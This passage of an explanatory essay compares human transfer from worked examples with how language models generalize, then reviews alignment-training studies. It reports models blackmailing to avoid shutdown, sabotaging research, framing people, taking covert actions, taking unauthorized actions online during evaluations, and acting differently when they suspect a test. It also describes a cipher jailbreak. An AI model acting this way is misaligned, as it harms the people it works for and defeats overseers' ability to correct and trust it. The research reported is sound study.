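Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of a story about repairing the filament of an expensive light bulb, to test the two kinds of similarity separately. In every version, the solution was to aim several weak beams at the filament from different directions. Two versions used lasers, which resemble medical rays, and two used ultrasound. The reason for using several beams also varied. In the versions that matched the tumour puzzle, one strong beam would have broken the glass. In the others, no available machine was strong enough alone. About fifteen students read each version and then tried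 the puzzle.

| Beam in the story | Reason for several beams | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Strong beam would break the glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound | Strong beam would break the glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser | Machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound | Machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, both changes reduced success by about the same amount. After it, the type of beam hardly mattered, but the mismatched reason still reduced success. Surface similarity had mainly helped students think of the story, while structural similarity helped them both think of it and use it.

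People can transfer a solution after several days if the surface match is close enough. In another of the study's experiments, some psychology students discussed the tumour puzzle in class, then were given the light bulb problem in a laboratory three to seven days later, with no mention of the class. Of these students, 81% solved it, compared with 10% of students from other classes.

Surface features can still mislead someone who has found the right example. Ross (1987), in *This Is Like That*, taught people probability formulas with worked examples and then varied the objects in new problems. If mechanics choose cars in the example but car owners choose mechanics in the new problem, learners tend to put the number of cars in the same place in the formula, even though the roles have swapped. Ross's experiments suggest that a similar story line mostly affects whether people recall an example,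 while similar objects affect how they match its parts to the new problem.

Novick and Holyoak (1991) gave college students a solved problem and then several analogous ones, with hints that removed some of the difficulties. Even students who knew which parts of the problems corresponded could fail, because they still had to adapt the old procedure to the new problem. This adaptation was a major source of difficulty.

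### How beginners and experts sort problems

If people search their memory by surface features, the features they notice in a problem should depend on how well they know the subject. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them.

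Both groups sorted the problems into between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems by their objects or wording. All eight put a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, and seven paired two problems about blocks on a slope. The doctoral students mostly grouped problems by the law of physics needed to solve them. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved with conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

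The researchers then wrote twenty problems that paired the same objects with different laws. One undergraduate sorted them entirely by surface features. He labelled two of them "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, although both depended mainly on conservation of momentum. A physics professor classified only one problem differently from the researchers. A fourth-year physics student sorted partly by law but separated force problems by the objects involved.

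The contrast between beginners and experts is less sharp than this suggests. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface similarity clearly harmed experts' judgements too, and that novices could use principles even though they relied mainly on surface features. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task in three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and their results differed from those of Chi and colleagues. The earlier study had tested only eight undergraduates, a small sample for a claim about beginners in general.

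### Comparing two examples

Learners can't tell from a single example which of its features matter, but they can by looking for what two superficially different examples share. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried to help students draw a general method from a single story by having them summarize it, or by adding a statement of the principle or a diagram. None of this helped much. When students described the similarities between two stories, they often worked out the general method without being asked to, and the quality of their descriptions predicted how well they did on the new problem. The same statements and diagrams were very helpful when added to two stories.

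Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the benefit came from the second story or from the comparison. They divided 77 students into four groups, then gave everyone the tumour puzzle.

| Stories | Task | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the same solution | Compare them | 47% | 68% |
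| Two with the same solution | Summarize only | 16% | 74% |
| One relevant, one unrelated | Compare them | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant, one unrelated | Summarize only | 25% | 30% |

When both stories were relevant, comparing them roughly tripled the success rate before the hint but made no real difference to the total success rate before and after it. Comparing apparently helped students notice that the stories were relevant, which the hint did for everyone else. But the students who compared the stories also spent more effort on them, and the researchers could not rule this out as the cause.

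The benefit did not last. After thirty minutes on an unrelated questionnaire, 11% of students who had compared two stories solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. After a week, the figures were 7% and 6%. With a hint, 71% of the students who had compared the stories solved it after thirty minutes and 47% after a week, so they had not simply forgotten everything.

Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got transfer after a week and a change of setting, but they had to use three stories, ask detailed questions about what the stories shared, and reword the puzzle to emphasize the common feature. Needham and Begg (1991) still considered transfer surprisingly low, at about half the participants in one experiment. They also pointed out that people who had spent about an hour on three similar stories and a problem might have guessed that the problem would match the stories.

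Comparison has also worked with more realistic material. In three studies of people new to negotiation, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. More guidance in comparing the cases helped further. A later paper by Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) calls comparison the best-established way to get people to transfer a method between problems that look different.

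### Varied stories, labelled steps and explanations

Well-chosen examples can help learners see which features matter. In *Role of Examples in How Students Learn to Categorize Statistics Word Problems*, Quilici and Mayer (1996) gave students worked problems for three statistical tests. In one set, each test had its own cover story, so students could tell the tests apart by topic. In another, the same cover stories appeared with all three tests, so students could not rely on topic. Students who studied the second set were more likely to sort new problems by the test they required.

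Learners can also copy a calculation without understanding what it is for. Catrambone (1998), in *The Subgoal Learning Model*, used probability examples in which one group of steps found a total by multiplying and adding. Some learners saw these steps labeled as finding the total. They were better than the others at adapting the calculation when a new problem still required the total but needed a different way of finding it. The label helped them see that they still had to find the total but could change the steps used to find it.

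Some students work out the reasons for an example's steps themselves. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) asked physics students to think aloud while they studied worked examples. The students who later solved more problems had more often explained why a step was needed and when it would apply. They had also more often noticed when they didn't understand something. The others tended to reread or paraphrase.

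That is only a correlation, since stronger students may simply have more to explain. In a 1994 follow-up by Chi's team, eighth-grade students who were asked to explain each sentence of a text about the circulatory system learned more than students who read it twice. This is better evidence that explaining causes learning, although the study used a text rather than worked problems. The evidence on transfer is weaker. Gentner and colleagues call the research inconsistent on whether studying single examples more intensively helps people recall them by structure. A model trained on written reasons also differs from these students because it receives the explanation instead of having to find it.

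### Are abstract examples better?

If surface features distract people, it might help to remove them. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2008), in *The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math*, taught undergraduates a simple system with three elements that combine like numbers on a three-hour clock. Some learned it with arbitrary symbols, and others with familiar objects, such as measuring cups that were one-third, two-thirds or completely full. All of them then had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar children's game with the same structure. The group that learned with symbols scored 76%, and the group that learned only with measuring cups scored 44%.

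Critics objected that the game was more like the symbols than the cups. Its objects had no meaningful sizes, so knowing about quantities of liquid could only hinder students. De Bock and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment and added a new test with concrete quantities. They reproduced the original result, but the students who had learned with concrete examples did better on the new test.

The criticism is convincing, and it fits the light bulb experiment. People transfer what they learn more easily to problems that look like their examples, and this also holds when the examples use abstract symbols. The original study shows that concrete details can do harm, but not that abstract examples are better in general. A teacher who knows what the later problems will look like has a reason to choose examples that resemble them.

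### What three similar examples imply

People sometimes have a good reason to generalize narrowly. If a teacher who wants to explain the word "animal" points to three Dalmatians, the choice is strange, and a sensible listener will suspect that the word means something narrower. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, call the underlying idea the size principle. It assumes that the teacher draws each example at random from the cases the rule covers:

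P(n examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)ⁿ

The formula applies to rules that cover all the examples, and any other rule has a probability of zero. Suppose one rule covers 10 cases and another covers the same 10 and 90 more. The probability of seeing three particular examples is 1 in 1,000 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000,000 under the broad one, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 1,000 to 1. A single example would favour it by only 10 to 1. If the learner initially thought the broad rule was fifty times as likely as the narrow one, one example would leave the broad rule ahead by 5 to 1, but three would put the narrow rule ahead by 20 to 1.

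This changes the calculation for the developer whose three lists all answered questions about cooking. That calculation took the questions as given, so more examples of the same kind made no difference. If a learner instead assumes that the developer drew the questions from all those that call for a list, every further cooking question makes "use lists for cooking" more likely.

How narrowly a learner generalizes depends on how they think the examples were chosen. If the developer used the first three questions to arrive, the lack of other topics is weak evidence about the rule. Xu and Tenenbaum found in 2007 that people interpreted a new word more narrowly when a teacher chose three similar objects to illustrate it than when the learners picked the objects themselves.

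### Testing models in similar ways

Psychologists who study how people learn categories distinguish between following a simple rule and judging by overall resemblance to known examples. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues applied this distinction to models in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. In their test, red circles and red squares are called "dax", blue squares are called "zim", and the model has to name a blue circle. A learner who uses the simplest rule will go by colour and answer "zim", but one who compares the blue circle with each example will be torn, because it shares its shape with a "dax" and its colour with a "zim".

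Small networks that the researchers trained from scratch always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training. When the examples appeared only in the prompt, the networks judged by resemblance and gave each answer about equally often. A pre-trained language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even with examples in the prompt, while one with a billion parameters hardly did. The researchers suggest that large models learn this tendency from the regularities of language. They also produced it in a small network by training it on problems that required a rule.

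The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether models and people are alike. Tests of analogy have compared the two directly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on several kinds of analogy problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then changed the order of the alphabet in puzzles about sequences of letters. People still did well, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 became less accurate. Both models are old, and newer ones may not have this weakness.

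These puzzles also leave out the step that people find hardest, which is thinking of the example in the first place. The example appears next to the new problem, as it does in any prompt with demonstrations. The closest human equivalent is a student who has just received the hint, and most students who received it could use the fortress story.

### Too little transfer, or too much

Fine-tuned models can generalize too little or too much from their examples. LIMA under-generalized when it failed to refuse the request about a neighbour's dog, much as Gick and Holyoak's students did. GPT-4.1 over-generalized when training on archaic bird names made it act as if it lived in the 19th century. Nothing in the experiments on worked examples resembles this change in behaviour, but the researchers weren't looking for changes of that kind.

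The size principle makes the bird result look even less like a human mistake. A 19th-century speaker could be asked about thousands of subjects, so 208 questions in a row about birds would be very unlikely unless the lesson was about birds. A person would very probably notice this, but fine-tuning usually takes no account of why the developer chose those questions. This may be partly why models apply a lesson so broadly even when the examples all cover one narrow topic.

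Most teaching methods that work for people aim to make them apply a lesson more widely. Comparing cases, varying the cover stories and labelling steps all help a learner see past an example's surface details. A developer whose model applies a lesson too rarely has good reason to try the same methods. A model that already applies the lesson everywhere also needs examples of cases where the lesson doesn't apply, which the experiments with fortresses and light bulbs did not test.

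## Does explaining the reason behind an example help?

A worked example can include the reason for an answer as well as the answer. If an assistant in an example declines to alter a company's sales figures, it could be following a rule about sales figures or a general rule against deceiving people. If it adds that false figures would mislead investors, the general rule becomes much more likely. Students seem to learn better when they explain what they study, and a stated reason might help a model too.

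*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, provides the most detailed evidence on whether reasons help a model. It compares several ways of training Claude models to resist temptation.

### Ten thousand refusals

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas to see whether they would do something seriously wrong. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models, including Claude 4, tried to blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues used this test and two others, in which the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

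The obvious remedy was to train on similar situations. The researchers had Claude write scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, so the model had under-generalized even though the training examples closely resembled the test.

The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the training responses. They instructed it to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses. With the best instruction, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The assistant refused in both datasets, but in the new one it considered its ethical obligations more carefully. In one transcript, it could have changed some performance data, but it reasoned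 that this would be falsifying records and decided to object openly to how the data was being used.

The number of examples doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, the results were similar.

### Advice to someone else with a dilemma

Both datasets closely resembled the test, so a good score might mean only that the model had learned to recognize this kind of test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

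In one example, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence that might affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers have begun to exploit the approval delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to pick a number because the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It asks why an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

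| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary refusals | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

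The advice dataset matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text, although its assistant never faces a temptation or takes any action. The researchers made it in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult and fairly serious problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
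5. Claude answered under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Leaving out step 4 gave a misbehaviour rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 gave 19%, not much better than no extra training, so nearly all of the benefit depended on rewriting the answers.

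This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the claim that reasons help. Claude was already instructed to follow the constitution in step 5, so its first answers probably contained some ethical reasoning too. The reasoning seems to have worked only after Claude revised it to closely match a particular set of principles.

### Were the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but none of their experiments changes only the reasons. The temporary instructions described values such as honesty and deference to people, so they could have changed the assistant's priorities, the amount of detail it gave and the actions it proposed. The most effective instruction combined several values that the researchers also tried separately. The rewriting step could also have improved the advice itself.

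A cleaner test would keep the actions and response lengths the same but replace the reasons with irrelevant ones. Chung and colleagues ran a similar control on worked solutions in a prompt, but Anthropic has not reported one for its training data.

One of its experiments suggests that context can strengthen an example even when the response stays the same. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when the researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before the responses. Bayes' rule offers a possible explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant with weak principles would refuse a temptation 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time when told to stop at nothing, while one with firm principles would refuse 95% of the time in both cases. An ordinary refusal then favours firm principles by about 1.2 to 1, and a refusal under the ruthless instruction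 favours them by nearly 5 to 1. A stated reason could work in the same way, by making the example much more likely under the intended rule than under its rivals.

Variety is another possible cause. The advice data drew on different sections of the constitution, whereas the test-like scenarios all had much the same plot. Another Anthropic experiment shows that variety can help even when the explanations don't change. The researchers took reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added descriptions of software tools and longer, more varied system prompts. The assistant never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the three tests improved faster, by a small but statistically significant amount. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so the gain can't be credited to the tools alone.

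The comparison rules out help from a stronger teacher, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the advice data and was trained on it. The researchers also kept the model's separate reasoning step off, so the reasons were those a user would read in the reply.

### A good score on the wrong test

Anthropic also runs automated audits for many kinds of misconduct. On an older version of these audits, the models trained on test-like scenarios were no less misaligned overall, although their scores on the three tests had improved greatly. The model trained on advice did best. The larger test-like dataset included the fuller ethical reasoning, so adding reasons did not make the training generalize when all the examples were nearly the same.

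Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4, but it is consistent with them.

Training on cases like the test can therefore leave a developer worse off, because it removes the visible symptom without fixing the underlying fault, and the developer loses a way of detecting that fault. Kutasov and colleagues still consider this training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's refusals.

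### Teaching the specification before the examples

Developers can also explain the intended behaviour before showing the model any demonstrations. They write synthetic documents about the specification, in the style of ordinary pre-training text, and train the model on them before it learns to chat. Many researchers call this stage midtraining.

Anthropic had a particular reason to try explaining its examples. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model given email access and a dramatic situation fell back on its pre-training data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

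Researchers had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, some of them critical of it. They also generated stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings. Training on a large mix of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and rates were still falling as the amount of data approached 350 million tokens. The improvement also persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

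The 19% rate can't be compared directly with the 1% from advice data, because it covers only the blackmail test and the starting rate was three times as high. Kutasov and colleagues don't know what makes the stories work. The stories might need to be about psychologically healthy AIs, or any stories about kind AIs might be enough.

Documents taught models the contents of the constitution better than chats with the same information did. One possible explanation is that models learn most of their knowledge from documents, while a chat in which an assistant states unfamiliar facts could teach the model that the assistant makes things up. But models that knew the constitution did not always act on it. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

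OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that choose badly. A third copy had no such documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

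The copies differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On a wider set of conversations, the copy trained on stories of good AIs scored about the same as the copy trained on stories of bad AIs, and both did better than the copy trained without the documents. On tasks where the model had to act, the copies did not differ significantly on average. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on stories of bad AIs behaved better. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures may make the subject more prominent to a model, whatever the AI in the documents does.

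OpenAI's training worked much less well than Anthropic's, and two differences might explain why. Many of Anthropic's documents described Claude by name, so later training on conversations with Claude could connect the assistant to the character in the documents. Anthropic's later training also included some examples of harmless behaviour, which OpenAI left out on purpose to isolate the effect of the documents. No experiment has yet tested either explanation. The amount of text and a lack of reasons don't explain the gap, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and its documents described why the AI had avoided the alternative.

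### An attempt with Gemini

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, then fine-tuned it on advice conversations that demonstrated them. They deliberately made the tests different from the training. In one test, the model acted as a therapist for a client with worsening delusions. In another, an automated auditor pressured it over five turns to abandon a trait.

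Fine-tuning on the conversations improved behaviour in all four safety tests, though only mildly in some. The documents helped in most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. These results are useful independent support because they come from a different company and model. But the team worked on the documents for many weeks before getting a positive result, and their early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

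Their experience also supports Anthropic's finding about rewriting. They recommend that anyone on a limited budget save the best model for criticizing and rewriting the examples, the stage that seemed to matter most.

Having a good reason for the examples did not prevent over-generalization. To teach the model to check what a user wants, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?". All the training requests needed clarification, so the model never saw when not to ask. The team suspects that a specification works better if it also explains when other considerations should override a trait. Their best version did this, but they did not test its effect separately.

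### Reasoning from the text of a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes another way to teach reasons, which the company developed for its o-series reasoning models. Ordinary safety training shows a model many requests with approved replies and leaves it to work out the policy behind them. OpenAI argues that this wastes data and produces badly placed boundaries between what the model accepts and what it refuses. Its alternative is to teach the policy directly:

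1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the prompt, and have the model reason about a request before answering it.
3. Remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a grader that can see the policy, to improve the reasoning further.

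In one sample, a user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the request, recalls that its policy forbids helping people break the law, identifies the cipher as a trick to get around that policy, and refuses.

Deliberative alignment puts the reasons in the model's reasoning before the reply, rather than in the reply itself as Anthropic's advice data does. A model trained this way can work out how the rule applies to each request, which should help with cases that look unlike the training examples. OpenAI found that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous. But GPT-4o doesn't reason before it replies, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the policy and how much came from reasoning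 first.

A later project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, compared the same models before and after this training. The policy concerned covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which used 26 evaluations, reports that the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Apollo Research cautions that the training did not eliminate the behaviour, and that models increasingly recognize such situations as tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they suspect they are being tested.

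Smaller models can learn to reason about safety without becoming reliably safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on reasoning written by seven other models. When a fine-tuned model answered a harmful request unsafely, it often answered the same request safely in more than half of eight attempts. The unsafe answers still contained reasoning in the style the model had been trained on.

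The researchers suspected that unsafe answers came from habits the model had before this training. For each of the eight answers, they compared the internal state of the trained model with that of the original and kept the answer for which the two differed most:

chosen answer = the answer r with the lowest similarity(h_trained(r), h_original(r))

Here h is the internal state of one of the network's layers at the last token of the answer. Choosing answers this way reduced the success of harmful requests by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but it also lowered scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The method's success fits the idea that the model's old habits persist despite its new reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because any answer that closely follows the new training will tend to differ from what the original model would have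 written.

Teaching the text of a rule also has a drawback. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that detailed lists of safety rules encouraged models to match requests against the list. The models became less helpful with harmless requests and remained vulnerable to dangerous ones that no rule mentioned. Training models to reason about varied cases worked better for both kinds of request. A rule can therefore be as ambiguous as an example, and a model may need cases to learn how far the rule extends.

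### Does the improvement last outside the tests?

By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the company's versions of the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Seven months later, its interpretability team was much more cautious about alignment training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

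The two accounts conflict less than they may seem to. Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after many attempts, and their first attempt, with test-like refusals, generalized poorly. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and models of the same class as Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the Claude models of late 2026, and they measured success largely in fictional scenarios. They also say that the methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Lindsey's judgement covers newer models and a wider range of training, but it is a general assessment rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

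Events outside the tests give some support to the cautious view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems or took other unauthorized actions online. The models were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and Anthropic accepts that its own security failed. But it also blames two faults in the models, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and motivated reasoning (arguing toward a conclusion one already wants).

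Motivated reasoning is a particular problem for a method that teaches through reasons. In the original blackmail tests, models often explained themselves at length. One called its plan an ethical grey area, then argued that being shut down would prevent it from serving its main goal. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a newer model's explanation, even a good one, may be weaker evidence of why it acts as it does. A developer who trains a model on reasons has to check how it acts in unfamiliar situations, because it can reason fluently about ethics whether it behaves well or badly.

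## Which changes to the examples make them teach what was meant?

Besides adding reasons, a developer can remove evidence for a false lesson or add evidence against it. Either change takes minutes to try or undo in a prompt. In training data, each attempt requires a new training run, and a fix that looks good on standard tests may only hide the problem.

### Editing the examples in a prompt

The easiest fix is to balance the labels. Even one "dog" among seven "cat" labels made a large difference to Qwen3-8B in Liu's experiment. The sample prompt for sorting product reviews in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* has one positive, one neutral and one negative review. An even mix can mislead the model when the real labels are uneven, such as when nine in ten complaints are urgent, so the prompt should then state the true proportion. Contextual calibration can correct any remaining bias toward one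 label, but neither balancing nor calibration helps a model that is following the wrong rule.

Varying the examples' wording, length and topic makes accidental patterns less likely. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends enough variety that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns, while Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends the same structure and formatting in every example. A writer can follow both by keeping constant whatever the model should copy and varying everything else. For example, a company whose software reads the replies needs the same layout in every example but can vary the opening phrase.

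Three examples are rarely enough for this. Suppose there are twelve incidental features, such as whether the customer is polite, and each is equally likely to be present or absent. Three examples all match on a given feature a quarter of the time, so on average they match on three of the twelve by chance. Six examples match on fewer than one on average.

Placeholders remove details that the model might copy. If every sample reply promises delivery on Friday, replacing "Friday" with {date} leaves no particular day to repeat. The model may then print {date} itself, because it can copy a placeholder as easily as a word. Putting the same placeholder in the customer's record and in the reply is safer, because the example then shows where the information comes from. Placeholders are a poor choice for training data, where varied real values also leave no single detail to copy and don't teach the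 model to write braces.

A contrasting case shows where the behaviour should not appear. In one of Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 used the intended rule more than twice as often when only that rule explained the examples. The best contrasting case differs from the other examples only in the feature that matters. The question about Peru showed the assistant that it shouldn't always use a list, but it also differed in topic from the questions about cooking. "How long should I boil an egg?" would have been better, because it is about cooking and needs only a short answer.

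Google advises against showing a model an "anti pattern" to avoid, such as a haiku that ends with a question, shown with an instruction not to end haikus that way. The advice seems sensible, because an anti-pattern puts the unwanted text in the prompt, where the model can copy it. A contrasting case shows a correct reply instead, though too many such cases could make the wanted behaviour too rare.

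### Saying what the examples are for

Google's guides differ on whether examples need instructions. *Prompt design strategies* says a writer can remove the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says clear instructions should always accompany examples, because models may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. The evidence favours the second view, since the audio models Piao and colleagues tested followed a format less reliably when given only examples.

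An instruction can also include its purpose. Anthropic suggests explaining that text-to-speech software will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, instead of just banning them. From this explanation, a model could infer that it should avoid tables too, which it wouldn't learn from any number of replies without ellipses.

A note that the examples are "only illustrations" gives the model much less information because it doesn't identify the accidental features. A developer could more informatively write that the examples show when to apologize, and that the products, opening phrases and lengths may vary. The evidence on how well such notes work is indirect and mostly old. Stating the rule in words had mixed results in Kossen and colleagues' test with flipped labels and did not help in Si and colleagues' test with punctuation. A developer can test a note by running the prompt with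 and without it on cases where copying an accidental feature would give the wrong answer.

Paech and colleagues warned that naming an unwanted phrase to ban it carries some risk. Anthropic recommends describing the desired output instead of the output to avoid.

### Leaving the examples out

An instruction without examples gives the model no accidental wording or length to copy. Bad examples can be much worse than none, as they were for the small model that copied its examples' brevity and stopped writing out its reasoning.

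Google recommends always including examples, while OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated ones and keeping those that express a product requirement or correct a measured fault. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens. Those prompts also had fewer repeated instructions and simpler tool descriptions, so the gain can't be credited to removing examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for its newest models, relies on written instructions and gives no advice about examples.

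Instructions alone work badly when the rule is hard to put into words, such as the line between a four-star and a five-star review. A good way to decide which examples or instructions to keep is OpenAI's procedure of starting with a prompt that works, removing one group at a time, and rerunning the same tests.

### Editing and filtering training data

False lessons in training data often come from two features that always occur together. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues built a set of restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 out of 4, and all the others scored 0, 1 or 2. A model trained on these reviews can do well by checking whether a review mentions ambiance and ignoring the customer's opinion.

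Counterfactual editing breaks such a link by changing one feature of an example and correcting its label if necessary. "The room was lovely and so was the food" scores 4. An editor could add "The room was lovely, but the food was inedible" with a score of 1, and "The food was lovely" with a score of 4. Both contradict the false rule. The editor has to know or suspect the false link, and the edits can create a new one. If a language model writes them all, they may share a length or style that the originals lack. A similar difference in length distorted Rao, Gong and colleagues' first results.

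Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, provide some evidence that an edit needs to remove the unwanted trait and keep the wanted one. They worked with replies that combined the two, such as French text in capital letters, and added a small number of "clean" replies without the unwanted trait. Clean replies in ordinary French kept the capitals rare and preserved much of the French. Clean replies that weren't in French also kept the capitals rare, but the model's use of French stayed close to where it had started.

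Filtering deletes the affected examples. It suits verbal habits because a word like "goblin" is easy to search for, and OpenAI filtered its training data this way. But someone has to notice the word first, and a simple search would also delete appropriate uses, which included most of ChatGPT's mentions of frogs. Filtering also removes most of the data when most examples contain both the good and the bad. In the experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, only 5% of the examples were clean, and a model trained on those alone learned much less of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples to match the full amount of training helped, but in some tests many replies then became unusable. When the problem is a single word, rewriting the sentence that contains it preserves the rest of the example.

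### Adding ordinary data

Mixing in ordinary examples can hide a bad habit from standard tests without removing it, even when the bad examples are a small part of the mix. Dubiński and colleagues cut the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data from 90% to 20%. When the system prompt contained a code template, the model's rate of misaligned answers fell only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

Training on ordinary chat afterwards worked much better. After 6,000 examples of insecure code and then 10,000 of ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the code template and almost none without it. The original GPT-4o, however, gave none with the template. Ordinary data can also weaken the intended lesson, as it did for some of Minder and colleagues' models.

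### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the replies alone and changes the requests. Two teams described it in October 2025, in papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*. One was Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, and the other was Wichers and colleagues. The method has four steps:

1. Identify a trait in the training replies that the model shouldn't learn, such as answering in Spanish.
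2. Add an instruction that requests it, such as "You always speak in Spanish", to each training prompt that has such a reply.
3. Fine-tune the model on these prompts and the unchanged replies.
4. Remove the instruction when people use the model.

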